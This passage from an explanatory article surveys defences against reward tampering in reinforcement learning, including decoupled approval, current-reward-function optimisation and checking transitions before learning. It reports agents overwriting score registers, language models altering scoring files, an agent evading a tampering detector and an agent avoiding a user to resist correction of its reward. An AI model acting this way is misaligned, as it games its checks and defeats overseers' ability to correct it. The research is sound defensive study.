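Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. The typical number of commands needed for an honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate went up for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable on its own, but the pattern agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that models return to tampering sooner when honest work earns less reward. The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and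 2025, so its exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

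## Ways to keep the reward out of the agent's reach

The language models in the coding benchmark could alter their scores because the scoring files were often in the same workspace as the task. A designer can move such files out of the workspace or, where that isn't possible, change how the agent learns so that it gains nothing from reaching them.

### Computing the reward somewhere else

Most current systems already separate the agent from its reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that simulators usually keep the reward channel apart from the simulated world, and that robots often work away from the computers that calculate their rewards. They compare this with computer security, where strong isolation makes it less likely that tampering is possible.

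In the one-byte world, the designer could keep the tally in a separate program that the terminal can't reach. The program would add 1 for each finished unit of work. Honest work would still earn 20, and writing 255 to the old byte would earn nothing.

Moving the reward calculation out of the agent's reach is harder for an emulated game. The game's own program keeps the score, so if ALE copied the score to a safe place after every step, it would copy any corruption too. ALE could count the remaining bricks instead, but the record of the bricks is in the same 128 bytes of memory as the score. Moving the calculation protects the code and the stored result, but not the data that the calculation reads.

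For some tasks, there is no safe place to put the reward calculation. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs most of a trading firm and earns reward for net profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, and the AI finds subtle changes to the profit calculation that inflate the result. The firm could catch this by selling everything and finding that assets it valued at $1 million fetch only $10. But regular sales on that scale would be expensive, so the firm loses a lot of money before anyone notices.

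Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. This is a prediction about future agents, not an experimental result.

### Hiding the score

A designer can also hide the score from the agent. Michaud and colleagues recommended removing the score display when testing reward learning, and a designer could likewise blank the score bytes in a memory observation. But blanking the digits may not be enough. In Arkanoid, the points waiting to be added reveal each award before it reaches the score. An agent that receives its past rewards as input could also add them up to reconstruct the score.

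Masking the score bytes stops an agent from reading them but not from writing to them. If the agent has commands for setting memory, it can still overwrite a score byte by chance and learn from the reward that follows.

Masking the score may slow down an agent that would have used it to work out where in memory to write, but it also keeps the agent from seeing its progress.

### Keeping a separate true score

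Kumar and colleagues reserve the true reward for evaluation because they can't detect tampering from the observed reward. The designer can base the agent's feedback on the true reward, but the copy that reaches the agent is still an observed reward.

A separate score reveals poor performance, as it did for the reward learner in REALab, but it doesn't prevent tampering. Calculating a true score may also be practical only in simulation. REALab's simulator tracks exactly which apples the avatar has collected, while the trading firm would have to sell its assets to find out what they were worth.

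### Comparing what was written with what is read

A low true score doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have tampered, or it may never have learned to find its way around. REALab helps to distinguish these cases by comparing the number written to a register with the number read from it afterwards:

$$d_t = \left| v_t^{\text{read}} - v_t^{\text{written}} \right|$$

Noise in the simulated physics causes small discrepancies, so Uesato and colleagues ignored those of 10 or less. This threshold would miss an agent that tampered with its reward register to keep it 9 too high, even though the agent would gain the equivalent of nine small apples at every step.

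The designer also has to check every register that feeds into the reward. If the avatar disturbs the score register, the feedback provider calculates a false reward and writes it to the reward register. The agent then reads the number the provider wrote, so only a check of the score register would reveal the problem.

ALE has no ready-made equivalent, because the game writes the score and ALE only reads it. A designer could modify the emulator to record every write to the score bytes and the instruction that made it, then look for writes from outside the scoring routine.

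Even a large discrepancy doesn't prove that the agent had an incentive to tamper. Random exploration or the world's ordinary physics can disturb a register, and sometimes the corruption affects only feedback that doesn't matter for the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing both the corruption and the true return with those of a baseline agent.

The agent trained directly on the true reward is a good baseline. It tampered in 6% of episodes in Unlock Door but only 1% in Seek-Avoid, where the avatar collects good objects and avoids bad ones. A rate of 6% would be normal in Unlock Door but suspicious in Seek-Avoid. The reward learner tampered in 68% of Seek-Avoid episodes, again far above the baseline.

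### Penalising tampering

A designer who can detect tampering can also penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled episodes. They then trained a reward learner whose reward fell as the network's estimated probability of tampering rose. If the estimate went above 50%, the episode ended.

In advance tests, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a reward learner that it had not seen before. When the researchers added it to the training of the agent that received the true reward, that agent's tampering rate fell from 6% to 2%.

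But the reward learner trained with the detector tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the 78% without it. It had learned to spin between a register's two blocks and move each one a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering an early end. The advance tests had used agents with no reason to evade the detector, so they gave little evidence of how it would perform against an agent that got more reward by evading it.

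This agent learned to tamper later in training than the ordinary reward learner, so a designer who checked only early on might have thought the detector had solved the problem. Uesato and colleagues suggest also using a detector outside training to decide whether an agent is safe to deploy.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues' main proposal, *decoupled approval*, separates the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. The feedback is *approval*, a supervisor's rating of an action and its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the approval of its next action.

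One way to stop an action from corrupting its own feedback is to have the agent describe the action to a supervisor before taking it. The supervisor would judge "write 255 to the byte" while the byte was still intact. However, someone would have to respond before every step. Decoupled approval aims for the same protection without the wait:

1. The agent samples an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
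2. It independently samples another action $k$, the *query*, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor gives the query an approval $\delta(s,k)$, which the agent receives after any corruption.
4. The learning algorithm uses this feedback to adjust the probability of the query, not of the action taken.

Suppose that tampering leads to a state $s'$ in which every piece of feedback is too high by the same amount, $c_{s'}$. The expected policy-gradient update is then proportional to

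$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last term is a product of two averages because the corruption depends on the action taken, and the agent samples the query independently of that action. The second of these averages is always zero:

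$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible queries must add up to 1, so adding the same amount to the feedback for every query can't favour one over another on average. The corruption cancels, and the expected update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback. With ordinary approval learning, the query is the action taken, so the feedback is too high precisely when the algorithm is adjusting the probability of tampering, and the corruption doesn't cancel.

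Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions. Working has an approval of 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives. Suppose the policy has one parameter, as in the earlier choice between working and overwriting, and starts with an equal chance of either action. A positive update to the parameter makes tampering more likely. The gradient is then 0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about working.

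| Action taken | Query | Feedback received | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| tamper | tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | +5 |
| tamper | work | 1 + 10 = 11 | −5.5 |
| work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| work | work | 1 | −0.5 |

Decoupled approval produces each of these four combinations equally often, so the average update is −0.25 and tampering becomes less likely. With ordinary approval learning, only the two combinations in which the action and the query match can occur, so the average update is (5 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25, which makes tampering more likely.

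Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting preferences. The decoupled policy-gradient agent favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs, while the ordinary approval agent did so in none. In some runs, the decoupled agent started with such a strong preference for tampering that it never explored enough to unlearn it.

The cancellation works only on average. If tampering added 10,000 instead of 10, the average update would still be −0.25, but individual updates would be around 5,000 in either direction. Severe corruption could therefore make learning very noisy even if it doesn't push the policy towards tampering.

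Q-learning needs an additional correction because the agent draws both the action and the query from a policy that changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so inflated feedback coincides with queries about tampering more often than it should. Uesato and colleagues compensate by making larger updates for queries the policy is less likely to choose. In the two-action example, the corrected Q-learner favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without the correction.

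### What decoupling achieved in REALab

The table shows the results in the Unlock Door task.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| reward learner with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
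| true reward, bypassing the registers | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the baseline. But it also had an advantage over the reward learner unrelated to decoupling, because its approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward. That approval contained long-term advice that the reward learner never received.

The ordinary approval agents are a fairer comparison. Decoupling cut their tampering rate from 18% to 6% with a policy gradient and from 26% to 12% with Q-learning. The policy-gradient agent's true return barely changed, from 13.4 to 13.7. Returns varied by up to 1 between the two runs, so this difference could easily be chance.

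Decoupling was unnecessary in Seek-Avoid, where the approving network had learned to avoid tampering. Both ordinary approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes, the same rate as the baseline. In Unlock Door, the approving network ignored tampering, as might happen if a human supervisor couldn't recognise it.

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small decision problems in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80% of the approver's true return. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all of the problems, and the ordinary version succeeded in 35%.

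### When the corruption depends on the query

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback for every query by the same amount. Overwriting a counter doesn't quite fit, because it replaces the feedback instead of adding to it. Suppose tampering in the two-action example sets the feedback to 10 for every query. The updates after tampering are then +5 and −5, which cancel, and the average over all four combinations is −0.125. The agent still moves towards working, but it learns nothing useful from the steps on which it tampers, so an agent that always tampered would learn nothing.

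A more serious failure occurs if an action raises only its own approval. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that writing to the counter is a good idea. If tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability $p$, the expected update in the two-action example is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(10p - 1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 10% and positive above that, so decoupling would still discourage an agent that rarely tampers but would encourage one that already tampers often. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method may keep working if tampering is rare enough. They consider their assumption too strong for many real settings and say that even REALab doesn't satisfy it.

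The method also needs accurate approval. People may find accurate approval harder to give when the query differs from the action taken, because they have to imagine what the query would have led to. The agents in REALab trained for far more steps than people could supervise, but Uesato and colleagues cite research in which agents trained with other approval-based methods learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

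### Judging the future by the current reward function

Another approach lets the agent plan with a reward function but changes which version of the function it uses. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function at time $t$, and let $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ be the reward it gives for state $S_t$. A standard planner at time $k$ chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

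where $m$ is the end of the episode. In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent instead maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The agent still predicts how its actions will change the world, including the code or settings of its reward function, but it judges every predicted future by its current reward function.

In the rocks and diamonds world, such a planner counts every rock in the goal area as −1, even if the settings change later, so it has no reason to visit the rock square and prefers to leave the rocks out. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the agent's action to the current reward function, because that function was in place before the agent acted.

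In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment in a similar world, where the agent can change the reward by pushing words around. They trained one network to predict how many rocks would be in the goal area and another to predict how many diamonds, and their agent used whichever prediction matched the current reward function. This agent did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds than a standard agent, which quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward.

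This method removes the agent's incentive to change the reward function, but it does not undo a change that has already happened. If the agent pushed the reward word by accident, it could still end up collecting rocks, because the changed function would then be its current one.

To use this method, an agent must apply its reward function to simulated futures. An ordinary reward learner can't do this, because it receives only a number after each real step and has no access to the function. Everitt and colleagues think most planning algorithms would be fairly easy to adapt, but algorithms without a model of the environment may be harder.

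### Accepting corrections

A designer may want to correct the reward function later, so it also matters how the agent responds to changes made by other people. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the agent takes into account that changing the function would change its later actions, so it may protect the current function, even from the designer. In the other, the agent plans as if it would follow the current function forever, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change.

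Another version of rocks and diamonds illustrates the difference. In this version, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. The agent that anticipates its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The agent that ignores the effect of changes doesn't avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

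These conclusions depend on further assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward function. This agent would visit the user as soon as it could, because it expects to learn something useful, but it might interrogate the user forcefully. It also depends on the designer to specify correctly how reliable each source of evidence is.

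### Why the inputs remain exposed

Using the current reward function doesn't protect the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and can exploit it to appear to be at its destination without driving there. The car doesn't need to change its reward function, because the current one already rewards this false position.

The method therefore protects a reward counter only if the reward function doesn't read it. If the function calculates reward from the work done and the counter merely stores the result, overwriting the counter gains the agent nothing. But if the function reads the counter, as ALE's code does, overwriting it can still increase the reward. In the one-byte world, a planner whose current function rewards changes in the byte would still go to the terminal and write 255. To prevent this, a designer would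 have to define the reward in terms of the work itself, which brings back the difficulty of measuring that work.

A possible remedy, already proposed for the delusion box, is to calculate reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from its latest observation. If the car knows that it has exploited a bug, its belief about its position should stay accurate, and it should receive no reward for the false reading. However, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose an agent represents 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order. A reward function that still used the old order would then reward the opposite behaviour.

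The observations must also show, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task. If the agent's only evidence of its position came from the faulty GPS receiver, the agent would have no accurate belief for the function to use.

### Checking an experience before learning from it

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a practical learning algorithm. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, the algorithm estimates how doing so would change the agent's behaviour.

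An experience, or *transition*, consists of a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. The agent stores transitions in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of them. It also has a reward model, $\hat{r}$, which predicts the reward for an action, and a Q-function, which estimates the return that will follow. The method works as follows:

1. Train the reward model and the Q-function on transitions that contain no tampering or gaming.
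2. Let the agent act, and compare the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, store the transition as usual.
3. If they differ by more than a set threshold, make two temporary copies of the agent. Train both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it.
4. Simulate both copies from the same starting states, and score their behaviour with the original agent's reward model and Q-function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
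5. Store the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, discard the transition and restart the episode.
6. Continue training the real agent and its reward model on the buffer.

The score for a simulated run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

In the one-byte world, an agent trained on honest work would expect no reward at the terminal. When it first wrote 255, the large reward would trigger a check. A copy of the agent trained on that transition would learn to go to the terminal, while a copy trained without it would keep working. The original reward model would give the first copy a lower score, so the agent would discard the transition.

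The agent doesn't reject every transition with a surprising reward. If it found a faster way to work, the copy that learned from that transition should score higher, so the agent would keep it. In one gridworld, a simpler method that discarded every large surprise failed to reach the best performance because it also threw out useful experience.

Opryshko and colleagues show that if the scores of both copies are within $\epsilon$ of their true returns, the method rejects any transition that would reduce the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would improve it by more than $2\epsilon$. The factor of two arises because one score may be too high and the other too low. However, $\epsilon$ is not guaranteed to be small in general.

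### Tests in seven environments

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four gridworlds and with three simulated robots, each of which offered a way to earn unintended reward.

| Environment | Intended task | Source of unintended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | move a box upwards | a cell that pays 5 but leads the agent to move the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | reach a goal without using a shortcut | no penalty for the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
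| Tomato Watering | water tomatoes | a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | collect diamonds | a switch that makes each rock worth 10 |
| Reacher | move a robot arm to a target | a payment of 50 for holding the arm in a small region for 15 steps |
| Ant | move a four-legged robot forwards | a sensor fault triggered by speed and hard contact with the ground |
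| HalfCheetah | run forwards | a sensor fault triggered by running fast with the front tip low |

The experiments used ten random seeds for each environment. The standard learners exploited the unintended rewards, while the new method performed about as well on the intended tasks as an agent trained on the true reward.

A simpler alternative did almost as well. Opryshko and colleagues stopped updating the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions without any checks. This agent's true performance matched that of the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. In Absent Supervisor, however, nine of its ten runs did worse than the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. The checks are therefore most useful when the initial data isn't enough to train an accurate reward model.

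The Tomato Watering result also depended on the researchers supplying a model that reliably tracked which tomatoes were really watered. The agent scored its two copies with this model, so the bucket couldn't fool it. In most experiments, the researchers simulated the copies using the environment's true rules. A learned model of those rules also worked in Box Moving, the only environment where they tried one.

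The checks take time because each one requires training two copies of the agent. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah.

### The need for trustworthy early rewards

The method can reject tampering only if the agent has already learned to value the task. In Box Moving, an agent with no initial training behaved like the standard learner. With 100 steps of initial training, some runs avoided the unintended reward. With 300 steps, all of them did, although most had not yet learned the best strategy.

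If the initial data contains the unintended reward, the reward model may learn to assign it a high value. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race as an example. A reward model that has learned to assign a high value to the points for hitting targets would not reject a policy that circles to collect them.

Later changes to the environment can also weaken the checks. In Absent Supervisor, showing ten supervisors instead of one made detection less reliable, even though the change was purely visual. The reward model had not seen such a grid during its initial training and made large errors.

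The initial data for the robots came from random movements in the full environment, because random movements were very unlikely to trigger the unintended rewards. In the gridworlds, random exploration found the exploits quickly, so Opryshko and colleagues collected the initial data in versions with the exploits removed. An Atari agent with commands for setting memory would also soon write to a score byte by chance, so its designer could withhold those commands during initial training.
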